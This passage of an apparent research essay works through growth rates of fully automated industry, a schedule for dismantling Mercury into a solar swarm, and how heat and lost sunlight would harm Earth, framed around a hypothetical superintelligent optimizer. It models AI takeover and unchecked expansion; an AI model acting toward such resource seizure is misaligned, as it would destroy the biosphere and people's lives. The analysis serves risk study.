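| Also time to build and deliver equipment | 14 months | 8.8 months |
| Also some output going to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Replacing workers with robots adds little to the doubling time because the robots would be cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that did the work of a $30-an-hour employee day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries adds more, bringing the doubling time to about 18 months before construction delays.

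No country could start growing this fast right away because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little metal and machinery, as Binder explains in another part of the series. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double once and another two to double again. An optimizer in a hurry might have to spend several years rebuilding Earth's industry, unless it could work from a much smaller seed.

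### From a year to weeks or days

Better technology could shorten the doubling time, and Binder looks for a lower limit by studying energy. In an all-electric economy based on today's solar panels, energy would be the slowest sector. It would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to build its own equipment, a period called the energy payback time. Such an economy can't grow faster than a rate of one divided by the payback time.

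Much of a solar panel's material is there to make it last for decades. Binder designs a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and only has to last a year. Including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy in 10.4 days as it took to make.

The factories that make this equipment take energy too. In a fast-growing economy most of them are new, so each has had little time to spread that energy over many products. Binder writes the full payback time as T + Kg, where T is 10.4 days, g is the growth rate, and K, which is 154 days squared, measures the energy tied up in the factories. The fastest possible growth is where g times the full payback time equals 1:

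Kg² + Tg = 1

This gives g ≈ 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent processing materials and building factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other designs have doubling times of ten days to a month, even with long delays for transport. He thinks advanced nanotechnology might double its energy supply in several days if it could do everything locally, with no power lines or long supply chains.

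These are limits on energy production, and other industries could be slower. In Binder's model of the economy with current technology, making energy free only cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. Sandberg's doubling time of 26 hours for a solar swarm also leaves out other industries, since it includes the energy for making and lifting the collectors but none for the factories. Being in space does help, because a collector at Earth's distance from the Sun receives nearly seven times as much sunlight as the average at a good site on the ground and doesn't need batteries for the night.

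### What could slow it down

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's article objected that the energy needed to make solar panels would keep the doubling time longer than they thought. The objection is right for present panels, and it is a strong reason to doubt that industry could double every week soon after robots take over. Binder's thin panels would solve this problem only if someone can develop and mass-produce them.

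Scarce materials are a smaller problem for the first few doublings. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold, but mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little harm. Later doublings are harder. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's current power use. He suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium.

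Different materials are scarce away from Earth. The panels are largely plastic, which requires carbon and hydrogen. Shubov reports that Mercury's soil is about 1 to 3 percent graphite, but the only water he lists there is at least 9 billion tonnes of polar ice. That much ice contains about a billion tonnes of hydrogen, far too little for a swarm around the Sun, so the builders would have to replace the plastic with glass or metal.

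Complex parts may be the hardest thing to speed up. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are so long. He has also argued in online comments (as djbinder) that chips probably wouldn't be the bottleneck with present methods, since they are a small part of the total and an economy can build more chip plants to make up for slow ones. But he admits that the problem may not be visible in the tables, because chips are counted with other products. The tables also cover a whole national economy, with thousands of specialized plants, so we can't tell from them whether a 1,000-tonne factory could grow at the same rate.

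Testing takes time as well. Binder's battery needs a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. A superintelligence might predict the result or find a reliable way to age the material faster. Testing for copying faults would be harder to speed up, because a fault that appears only after ten generations takes ten generations to find by experiment.

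Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would transform the economy, but it is little more than four doublings. Dismantling a planet takes dozens, so an optimizer would have to automate everything.

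The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair. The estimate that industry could double every year is fairly solid if full automation happens, because it relies on production methods that already work. Doubling in weeks needs several new technologies to work together at enormous scale, and doubling in a day has little support beyond energy calculations and the example of living things.

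### How far self-replication has got

By 1980 researchers had built simple devices that could copy themselves from ready-made parts in special surroundings, and Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant in Japan where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. NASA's study team wanted a self-replicating factory working on the Moon early in the 21st century. Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had built one and that the technology might be centuries away. He proposed a "guided" factory, which people would operate and supply with its most complicated machinery from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* also describes complete closure, where a factory makes all of its own parts, as very challenging.

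Robots have improved a great deal since then. Binder wrote in August 2026 that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that a child-sized humanoid cost about $13,500, but that the machines and factories needed to automate production did not yet exist. The industrial economy as a whole, including its human workers, is still the only system that makes all its own parts from raw materials.

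### From 1,000 tonnes to the mass of Mercury

Suppose an optimizer lands a 1,000-tonne seed on Mercury. The planet's mass is 3.30 × 10²³ kg and the seed's is 10⁶ kg, so the seed has to grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁷. The number of doublings is

log₂(3.3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 58

A 100-tonne seed like NASA's would need three more doublings, and a 30-gram replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their intergalactic probes, would need 25 more. The table shows how long 58 doublings take and how much power the last one needs, assuming 40 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery and ignoring the energy needed to lift it off the planet.

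| Doubling time | Time for 58 doublings | Power during the last doubling, as a share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 52 years (Freitas's probe) | 3,000 years | 0.001 percent |
| 1 year | 58 years | 0.05 percent |
| 1 month | 4.8 years | 0.7 percent |
| 1 day | 58 days | 20 percent |

Heat would end this growth early on Mercury. If all the energy used in manufacturing becomes heat there, a base that doubles daily produces more heat than the surface can radiate at 2,000 K after about 38 doublings, and one that doubles yearly does so after about 46. Even in the yearly case, the machinery would then have less than 1/4,000 of the planet's mass. The remaining doublings would have to happen mostly in space or wait until enormous radiators were built. From then on, the schedule would depend on how fast the machines could launch material, which is one reason Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for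 Mercury, with a five-year processing cycle, takes decades.

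## Mercury taken apart in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the best-known timetable for dismantling a planet. Their plan to launch probes to other galaxies needed a power source, and they chose Mercury to build it from because it is small, airless, rich in metal and close to the Sun. On their assumptions, automated machinery takes the whole planet apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

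In this scheme, machines on Mercury dig up rock and launch it into space with mass drivers. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet. The machines use that power to launch more rock, which is used to make more collectors.

### The assumptions

The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the ground. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the panels catch 9 gigawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses material or goes to waste. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so the 0.3 gigawatts used for lifting can raise 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year.

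"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years. Each square metre of collector weighs 3.92 kg, which is half the planet's mass divided by the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

On these figures, one kilogram of rock becomes half a kilogram of collector, with an area of 0.128 square metres. The collector catches about 1,150 watts of sunlight and delivers 384 watts to Mercury, of which 38 watts goes into lifting rock. That is enough to lift another kilogram in 2.7 days, but the builders have to wait five years before the collector starts working.

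### The delay equation

Let M be the mass lifted so far and τ the processing time. The launch rate is then

dM/dt = r₀ + a·M(t − τ)

where r₀ is what the first panels lift, about 10⁹ kg a year, and a is how many times its own mass a kilogram of lifted rock can raise in a year once it is working. One kilogram every 2.7 days makes a about 135 per year. The equation uses M(t − τ) because only rock that left at least τ ago has become collectors.

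For the first five years only the original panels do any lifting, and M is r₀t. During the next five the first collectors join in, which adds a term that grows with the square of the time, and each later cycle adds another:

M(t) = r₀ [t + a(t − τ)²/2 + a²(t − 2τ)³/6 + …]

Each term starts counting when its bracket becomes positive. The table shows the result for a five-year delay.

| Year | Mass lifted (kg) | Power reaching Mercury (watts) |
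|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| 15 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 25 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 | 1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 35 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ |

The machines have lifted less than 0.5 percent of Mercury after 30 years and half of it after 35. They finish in about 35.6 years, or 35.2 if we allow for gravity weakening as the planet shrinks. About 98 percent of the mass leaves in the last four years, which agrees with Armstrong and Sandberg's description.

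The paper's total is four years shorter than the rebuild's. The paper has graphs but no equations, so any explanation is a guess, but one change to the rebuild nearly closes the gap. If machines on the ground sort the rock and lift only the usable half, each kilogram lifted makes twice as much collector. Then a doubles to about 269, the mass to lift halves, and the time falls to 31.5 years.

Either way, the swarm is complete five years after the last rock leaves Mercury. When that rock leaves, the working collectors catch less than 1 percent of the Sun's light, because nearly all the material is still in the factories.

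### Why the processing time matters most

After the first few cycles, M grows at a steady rate s. Putting M ∝ e^(st) into the equation, and ignoring the original panels, gives

s = a·e^(−sτ)

For a = 135 and τ = 5 years, s is 0.98 per year, so the lifted mass doubles every eight and a half months. The next table gives rough estimates for shorter delays, calculated from the delay equation. Armstrong and Sandberg published only the five-year case.

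| Processing time | Doubling time | Time to lift all of Mercury | Time to lift only the usable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35.6 years | 31.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| None | 2 days | 3.4 months | 7 weeks |

The energy needed to lift material matters much less than the processing time. If every kilogram took twice as much energy to lift, the time required would rise from 35.6 years to 41, and if it took ten times as much, to 59. Cutting the processing time from five years to one would save more than 25 years.

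Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a much less optimistic estimate by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, working with the astronomer Phil Plait, that the collectors would take 174 years to collect as much energy as was spent on dismantling Mercury. If Knapp and Plait started from roughly the same binding energy, their collectors must have gathered only about 3 × 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies would recover all the energy within three days, including the nine-tenths that doesn't go into lifting material.

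The five-year figure is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and Armstrong and Sandberg give little support for it. They note that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day year, which suggests that they meant it to be cautious. But they count the mass of the collectors and leave out the factories. If the flow of rock doubles every eight and a half months, the factories that process it must double as quickly. Binder estimated that a fully automated economy using present methods would double in 12 to 14 months, including mining costs and construction delays. The 31-year schedule therefore needs somewhat better industrial methods than today's, even with robots doing all the work. The one-month case needs industry that doubles in 12 days, close to the limit Binder found for very thin solar panels.

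The rock mined first may also be less useful than the 31-year estimate assumes. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, but most of the iron is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) puts the crust at only 1 percent iron, 7 percent aluminium and 10 percent magnesium. The machines would be digging in the crust for the first 30 years. If they could use only the aluminium, the delay equation would give about 50 years.

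A better start could save some of this time. The schedule is slow to reach the power that panels on Mercury itself could supply, so thequantummilkman suspects that the paper is missing something. Panels on the ground don't have to be launched into orbit, so the builders could probably lay them in much less than five years. If they began with panels across the whole sunlit face, the rest of the work would take about 18 years.

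### Heat at the surface

Lifting Mercury in four years takes an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. Only a tenth of the power delivered to the planet goes into lifting, so the total would be about 1.4 × 10²³ watts. Mercury's surface would radiate only 4 × 10¹⁸ watts at 1,000 K, and sixteen times as much at 2,000 K. If the other nine-tenths of the power became heat on the ground, the surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice as hot as the Sun's.

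On the delay equation's schedule, waste heat would exceed what Mercury's surface can radiate at 2,000 K in about year 26, when the machines would have lifted less than a ten-thousandth of the planet. By thequantummilkman's estimate, heat would add decades to millennia to the 31 years.

But Armstrong and Sandberg's budget doesn't require all this heat to appear on Mercury. Refining can happen in space, where factories have room for radiators. Rock launched hot can also carry away about 1 megajoule of heat per kilogram. At first, lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so the rock can remove all the waste heat from the surface if the receivers, diggers and launchers together are at least 90 percent efficient.

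That is very demanding. Smith says receivers typically turn 85 to 92 percent of a microwave beam back into electricity. At 92 percent, the launchers and diggers could lose only about 2 percent of the power they receive, and at 85 percent the receivers alone would produce too much heat.

If the machinery misses the target, the excess heat has to radiate away, and the builders have to slow down. The table gives rough estimates of how long the lifting then takes, allowing for the planet's shrinking surface and assuming that rock leaving at 1,000 K carries half as much heat.

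| Waste heat at the surface for each joule of lifting | Ground at 2,000 K | Ground at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 joule | no delay from heat | 500 years |
| 1/5 joule | 45 years | 2,000 years |
| 1/2 joule | 380 years | 8,000 years |
| 1 joule | 1,000 years | 19,000 years |
| 9 joules (nothing refined in space) | 12,000 years | 200,000 years |

The figures for 2,000 K are probably too optimistic. Mercury's core is partly molten, so it is already near that temperature, and the deep rock is hot too. This material carries its own heat away when it leaves, but it can't absorb much more without exceeding 2,000 K. If none of the rock could absorb waste heat, a ninth of a joule of it would mean about 150 years of lifting instead of no delay. But silicate rock can hold about twice as much heat per degree as thequantummilkman assumes, which helps while the machines are removing the cold outer layers.

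### Ways around the heat limit

One of thequantummilkman's suggestions is to do most of the lifting from orbit. Machines would toss rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy cup-shaped satellite would sweep past and catch it. Throwing a kilogram 500 metres high on Mercury takes less than 2 kilojoules, about 1/5,000 of the energy it needs to escape. The satellite would supply the rest from its own motion and keep nearly all the heat of the impact, which it could radiate into space. A satellite a hundred times as heavy as its catch would warm by about 180 degrees. Heat on the ground would hardly matter if the satellite could survive repeatedly hitting rock at over 4 kilometres a second, but whether it could is an open question.

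Radiators are the more conventional way to shed the waste heat. If the surface machinery wastes half a joule for each joule of lifting, finishing in four years would take radiators with about 1,700 times Mercury's surface area, running at 1,000 K. At a kilogram per square metre, they would weigh less than a millionth of the planet. Getting the heat to them is much harder than finding the material. If each kilogram of coolant carried a megajoule, nearly three kilograms would have to flow to the radiators for every kilogram of rock leaving the planet. Bradbury gave no figures for pumping coolant through his radiator stalks.

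Another idea is to spin Mercury apart by shining the Sun's whole output on one side of its equator, which would put the energy into motion instead of heat. By thequantummilkman's estimate, bringing the equator to escape speed would take about 11 years, though material would come loose a little sooner, at orbital speed. But mirrors on the ground would have to reflect nearly all the light, because absorbing even one part in five million would heat the surface past 2,000 K. Smith mentions coatings that reflect more than 99.99999 percent, which would be good enough for laser light of a single colour if they could survive on hot, moving ground. The method also requires a finished swarm, so it can't help to build one.

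Mirrors couldn't boil Mercury away into space, because mirrors and lenses can't make sunlight brighter than it is at the Sun's surface. They could bring at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to the planet and heat it to about 5,800 K. At that temperature iron atoms move at about 1.5 kilometres a second, well short of escape speed. Because of this limit, Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors can't just reflect sunlight at Mercury in the last years. They have to convert it first, for example into electricity, and send the power as microwaves or laser light. The paper describes the energy as "transformed and beamed back to Mercury" but doesn't specify the kind of beam.

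### The speed of digging

To move the planet in four years, the machines would also have to launch an average of 2.6 trillion tonnes a second. Digging across the whole surface would lower the ground by about 70 metres an hour on average, and the launchers and receivers on it would have to move down with it.

Smith describes a mass driver that fires a 290 kg load every five seconds. Launching Mercury in four years would take 45 trillion of these drivers, each with less than two square metres of ground. If each driver instead fired an unbroken stream of rock weighing a tonne per metre, the job would still take about 600 million of them, each on a patch 350 metres across. But each would have to be nearly a kilometre long to bring the rock to escape speed at the acceleration Smith uses, a thousand times Earth's gravity.

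No law of physics rules out removing the last 98 percent of Mercury's mass in four years, but this step looks much less certain than the growth before it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that automation can overcome sheer scale, which is reasonable while there is room to add equipment. Near the end there is no more room, because the planet's surface is fixed and then shrinks. Spreading the digging over a century would cut the launch rate by a factor of 25.

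### How much of Mercury a swarm needs

An optimizer that mainly wanted power could avoid most of these problems by using less material. The 3.92 kg per square metre comes from dividing the available mass by the area to be covered, and it would make iron sheets half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect something closer to a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. An iron film that thin weighs about 8 grams per square metre, and surrounding the Sun with it at Mercury's distance would take a thousandth of the planet's mass.

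Suppose the collectors weigh 40 grams per square metre including struts and equipment, a hundredth of the original figure. The builders then need to lift only 1 percent of Mercury, and each kilogram makes a hundred times as much collector area. With the processing time still at five years, the delay equation gives about 17 years for the lifting and 22 years for the complete swarm.

The heat problem also shrinks. thequantummilkman shows that lifting a small share of the planet takes about five-thirds of the same share of its binding energy, which is about 3 × 10²⁸ joules for 1 percent. Even if the machinery wasted a joule as heat for each joule of lifting, ground at 2,000 K could radiate that heat in 14 years.

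The main-belt asteroids might be used instead of Mercury, although their total mass is only about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, less than 1 percent of Mercury's. If half of that were usable, it would provide 28 grams for each square metre of a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Small bodies are also easier to cool during dismantling, because they have much less binding energy per square metre of surface. However, sunlight in the belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, and journeys are long.

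Capturing the Sun's output is much easier than dismantling a planet. An optimizer could have nearly all the Sun's power while most of Mercury was still there. After that, it would have energy to spare, so how fast it could take planets apart would depend on heat and digging.

### Getting collectors into their orbits

Mercury circles the Sun close to a single plane, but a swarm that catches all the sunlight needs orbits tilted at every angle. Armstrong and Sandberg allow time to place the collectors but include no separate energy for it. Launching straight from Mercury into evenly spread orbits takes an average of about 1,100 megajoules per kilogram, more than a hundred times the energy needed to leave the planet. Launching half of Mercury's mass this way would take about six days of the Sun's output.

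The early collectors can avoid using this extra energy by staying near Mercury's orbital plane, where there is plenty of room. The growing swarm can power the later ones. Including this energy in the calculation would probably add a few years to the schedule, and more for a project that needed tilted orbits from the start.

Thin collectors can also steer with sunlight, which pushes on anything that reflects it. A perfect mirror weighing 8 grams per square metre could tilt its orbit by 90 degrees in a little over a year, while one weighing 3.92 kg per square metre would need about 600 years. This is another reason to expect an optimizer to build a swarm of lightweight collectors.

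### Crowded orbits and collisions

A full swarm would be extremely crowded. In Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, an astronomer's study of what happens to such swarms after their builders stop looking after them, the average time before something hits a given collector is roughly

t ≈ (T / 2πF) × (d / R)

where T is the orbital period, F the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers, d the thickness of the swarm and R its distance from the Sun. The formula applies to collectors on random orbits. For a thick swarm (d = R) that covers the whole sky at Earth's distance, it gives about two months. At Mercury's distance it gives two weeks.

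Collisions would destroy the swarm sooner than that. With so many collectors, some would crash almost at once, and their fragments, moving at tens of kilometres a second, would break up others and produce more fragments. Lacki calculates that this cascade would grind down a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun in about two days.

Careful arrangement helps less than one might expect. Two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun always cross unless they lie in the same plane, so each ring of collectors needs its own distance from the Sun. Lacki suggests tilting each ring slightly more than the one inside it, so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction and collide gently if they drift together. But if the collectors are about as deep as they are wide, a swarm of rings that never cross must be roughly as thick as its distance from the Sun to cover the whole sky. Flat collectors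 that always face the Sun could sit closer together. Collectors could also be packed more densely if those on one ring passed through gaps in another, but then every collector would need working navigation and propulsion.

Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the collectors need careful coordination but see no major difficulty, because suitable orbit designs exist and each collector has plenty of energy for small corrections. That is a fair answer for a working swarm, but the upkeep would still be enormous. A swarm at Mercury's distance would have 42 million billion collectors of one square kilometre each. If each failed once a century, 13 million would fail every second, and something would have to repair or remove each one within days.

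The risk of collision is much smaller during construction. When the last of Mercury is launched on the 31-year schedule, the working swarm covers less than 1 percent of the sky. By Lacki's formula, each collector would then last about four years before a collision, even if the orbits were random. An optimizer could also stop at partial coverage, since half the Sun's output is still 2 × 10²⁶ watts.

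Very light mirrors might not need to orbit. A footnote in *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) describes a design by McInnes in which the pressure of sunlight holds collectors in place above the Sun's high latitudes, where orbiting ones would have to cross. A perfect mirror can float at any distance from the Sun if it weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Enough of them to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh a five-thousandth as much as Mercury. Lacki warns that a mirror could fall out of balance if it pointed the wrong way or became less reflective, so this design needs maintenance too.

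### A smaller swarm at Mars

Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, chose Mars for a much more modest project. His swarm would supply Earth with 18.5 terawatts, the world's power use in 2019. Its 5.5 billion mirrors, each 20 metres across, would reflect sunlight onto power stations on Mars, which would send the energy to Earth as infrared beams and microwaves. At 290 kg each, the mirrors would weigh 1.6 billion tonnes in all, about a two-hundred-billionth of Mercury's mass.

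He prefers Mars because people and equipment can get there. Mercury's surface swings between about 450 °C and −170 °C, and the flight plan for the BepiColombo spacecraft, launched in 2018, called for seven years and nine planetary flybys to reach orbit there. But sunlight is weaker at Mars, so collectors there need 23 times the area of collectors at Mercury to produce the same power.

Smith's mirrors would take about fifty years, including four to set up the first base. The number of mass drivers limits the pace, not the supply of energy. With a single mass driver, the swarm doesn't reach full size within 125 years, even if 90 percent of its power stays on Mars. Adding one mass driver a year brings the time down to 47 years. At one launch every five seconds, a single driver would need about 870 years to complete the launches. A fleet that grows by one driver a year would need about four decades,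 and a fleet that doubles every year would need about nine years.

The mirrors would have to orbit much higher than the 55 km above the ground that Smith proposes, because Mars's thin air would drag them down almost at once at that height. The swarm would deliver about a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output to Earth. The abstract gives its efficiency as up to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output, but that percentage applies only to the light the mirrors catch.

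Smith's plan takes 50 years and Armstrong and Sandberg's takes 31 because they assume the equipment grows in different ways. Smith adds launchers at a fixed rate and gets enough power for one planet. Armstrong and Sandberg use every collector to help build more, so their machines lift 200 billion times as much material as Smith's in less time. An optimizer with self-replicating machinery and no crew to protect would have little reason to start at Mars.

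## What the expansion would do to Earth, and when

People on Earth could be in danger long before the planet is dismantled. Heat from fast-growing industry could ruin the climate within about fifteen years. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could cut off Earth's sunlight a few decades after work starts on Mercury, or sooner if the collectors are lightweight. Dismantling Earth would come last. The Sun puts out enough energy in a week to do it, but the work would probably take far longer.

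### The heat ceiling on Earth's industry

Earth can shed industry's waste heat only by radiating it into space. At present this heat hardly matters, because it is tiny compared with the sunlight Earth absorbs. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and Earth absorbs about 70 percent of it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

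Suppose industry adds heat equal to a share q of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The planet then has to radiate more, and by the Stefan–Boltzmann law its average surface temperature rises from 288 K to about

T = 288 × (1 + q)^(1/4)

The heat from today's energy use warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm it by 0.7 K. Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would add to the warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and probably warms the planet by about 3 K. One percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, so at the same ratio the warming might be nearer 2 K.

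In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) follow this kind of growth on Earth-like planets up to the loss of liquid water. They find that a planet can become uninhabitable before its industry uses as much power as the planet receives from its star. They also consider warming of 10 to 12 K, which would at times make many places where people now live too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors. By the formula, that much warming takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, a thousand times present energy use, or ten doublings.

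Ten doublings would also bring industry's heat close to the level that could evaporate the oceans. Air full of water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space, even if the surface gets much hotter. Earth radiates about 240 today, so if industry added another 40 to 60, the surface could keep warming until the oceans had evaporated, even if industry stopped growing. At that level of heating, evaporation would take thousands of years, but today's climate would be lost much sooner.

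The table shows how long growth would take to reach each stage, starting from today's energy use.

| Effect on Earth | Added heat (watts) | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K of warming, before feedbacks | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 | 6 years | 6 months |
| 10 to 12 K of warming | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |
| Average surface temperature of 100 °C | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 13 years | 13 months |
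| Oceans boiled away | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 22 to 26 | 22 years | 26 months |

Actual warming would lag behind the heat because the sea takes time to warm. Heating the top 70 metres of water would delay 10 K of warming by about a year if industry doubles yearly, and by four months if it doubles monthly. Industry would also start slowly. If the first two doublings took six years, as Binder estimates for electricity, the ten years in the table would become about fifteen.

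Nachtrieb and Smith give a longer time because they assume slower growth. They define a "Kelvin limit", the point where waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and expect it in 67 years if energy use grows 15 percent a year. Their starting temperature leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, which puts the limit about one doubling of energy use too late. They make a larger error in the opposite direction by applying 15 percent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, to all energy use, although AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's electricity use alone and correcting the temperature gives about a century.

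The table counts only new heat, from sources such as fusion plants or power beamed down from orbit. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would run out of room. Panels that averaged 40 watts per square metre, day and night, would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if they covered all the land on Earth. That is only eight doublings from today's power use, and the last doubling would take up half the land, so people relying on solar panels would lose their farms before the added heat ruined the climate.

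### Boiling the oceans

Discussions of AI risk sometimes mention a superintelligence "boiling the oceans". The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water. Heating a kilogram from a few degrees to 100 °C and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 megajoules, so boiling all of it would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in ten seconds, but the sunlight reaching Earth would take more than 700 years to deliver it.

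Seawater contains deuterium (heavy hydrogen), which can be used as fusion fuel. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, fusing all of it would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil the oceans about 4,000 times. An optimizer would boil them only as a side effect of running more and more machinery on the planet, after the climate had already collapsed.

A superintelligence could also delay the damage by storing waste heat in the sea. Warming the whole ocean by one degree takes about 6 × 10²⁴ joules. If industry doubled every month and pumped all its waste heat into deep water, it could in principle go through sixteen doublings before the ocean warmed by that much. It would then have to shut down or leave almost at once, because the next few months of growth would add many times as much heat. Shading the planet would help less. Even blocking all sunlight would offset only 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of industrial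 heat, a level industry would reach less than three doublings after the point where warming reaches 10 K.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had this limit in mind when he said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that if AI-driven fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" (quoted in *Forget woke chatbots*). The arithmetic supports him if the growth stays on Earth for at least ten doublings. Whether it would stay that long depends on how soon the optimizer could move its industry into space.

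### Losing the sunlight

A more familiar argument is that people would freeze. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI could destroy the biosphere without wanting anything from it, because the biosphere will freeze over once the AI encloses the Sun. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that climate damage from rapid industrialization was more important than the Dyson sphere and easier to believe. Christiano seems to be right that the climate damage would come first, provided that industry grows on Earth before it expands into space. But an AI that left early and kept its factories on Earth small could block the sunlight without ever having overheated the planet.

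On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury, Earth would darken suddenly, because the swarm's area roughly triples each year towards the end. If rock became working collectors as soon as it left the planet, sunlight on Earth would hardly change until about year 27, and nearly all the dimming would happen in the next four years. The five-year processing time delays the dimming by five years.

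How much light it blocks depends on how the collectors are arranged. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for collectors on random orbits, which often shade one another. If their total area is τ times the area of the sphere they orbit on, they block a share of the light equal to

1 − e^(−τ)

The table gives rough estimates for both arrangements.

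| Year of the schedule | Light blocked if collectors never overlap | Light blocked on random orbits |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 32 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 33 | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| 34 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 35 | 27 percent | 24 percent |
| Swarm complete, early in year 36 | 100 percent | 63 percent |

Many crops could grow in the 37 percent of sunlight that would get through a random swarm, though with much smaller harvests. But Lacki calculated that a full swarm on random orbits would grind itself to dust within days, so an optimizer would have to arrange the collectors carefully to capture all the Sun's power.

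The table also assumes that the collectors spread evenly around the Sun from the start. Early collectors would more likely stay close to the plane of Mercury's orbit. Seen from the Sun, Earth is never more than 7 degrees from that plane. A band reaching 7 degrees to either side covers only 12 percent of the sky around the Sun, so a swarm packed into it could black out Earth all year with an eighth of the full number of collectors, a number it would reach in year 34. Even earlier, a narrower band would darken Earth for days or weeks each May and November, when Earth crosses the plane.

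With lighter collectors, full darkness would come sooner, in about year 22, and with a processing time of a month it could come in less than two years. An optimizer could also leave a gap to let sunlight through to Earth, giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Cold or heat

Darkness would end farming and most life that depends on photosynthesis. World grain stocks would last three or four months. People could grow some food under lamps if they had power, but only a small fraction of what they eat now.

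It is less certain that Earth would freeze. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the collectors turn about two-thirds of the energy into heat and radiate it as infrared. If that infrared spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 225 watts per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and would absorb nearly all of it. Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from sunlight, after reflecting 30 percent. If the optimizer also used the remaining third of the energy inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive about 340 watts per square metre in total, well above what it absorbs now.

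So Earth could go dark without losing most of its heat. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, allows for this when he says people would need sunlight "not transformed to infrared". The air would absorb much of this infrared at high altitude, which warms the ground less than sunlight does, so finding the surface temperature would require a climate model. But a closed swarm would not be enough to produce Soares's frozen biosphere. The optimizer would have to aim its waste heat away from Earth, send much of the power out of the solar system, or take the Sun apart.

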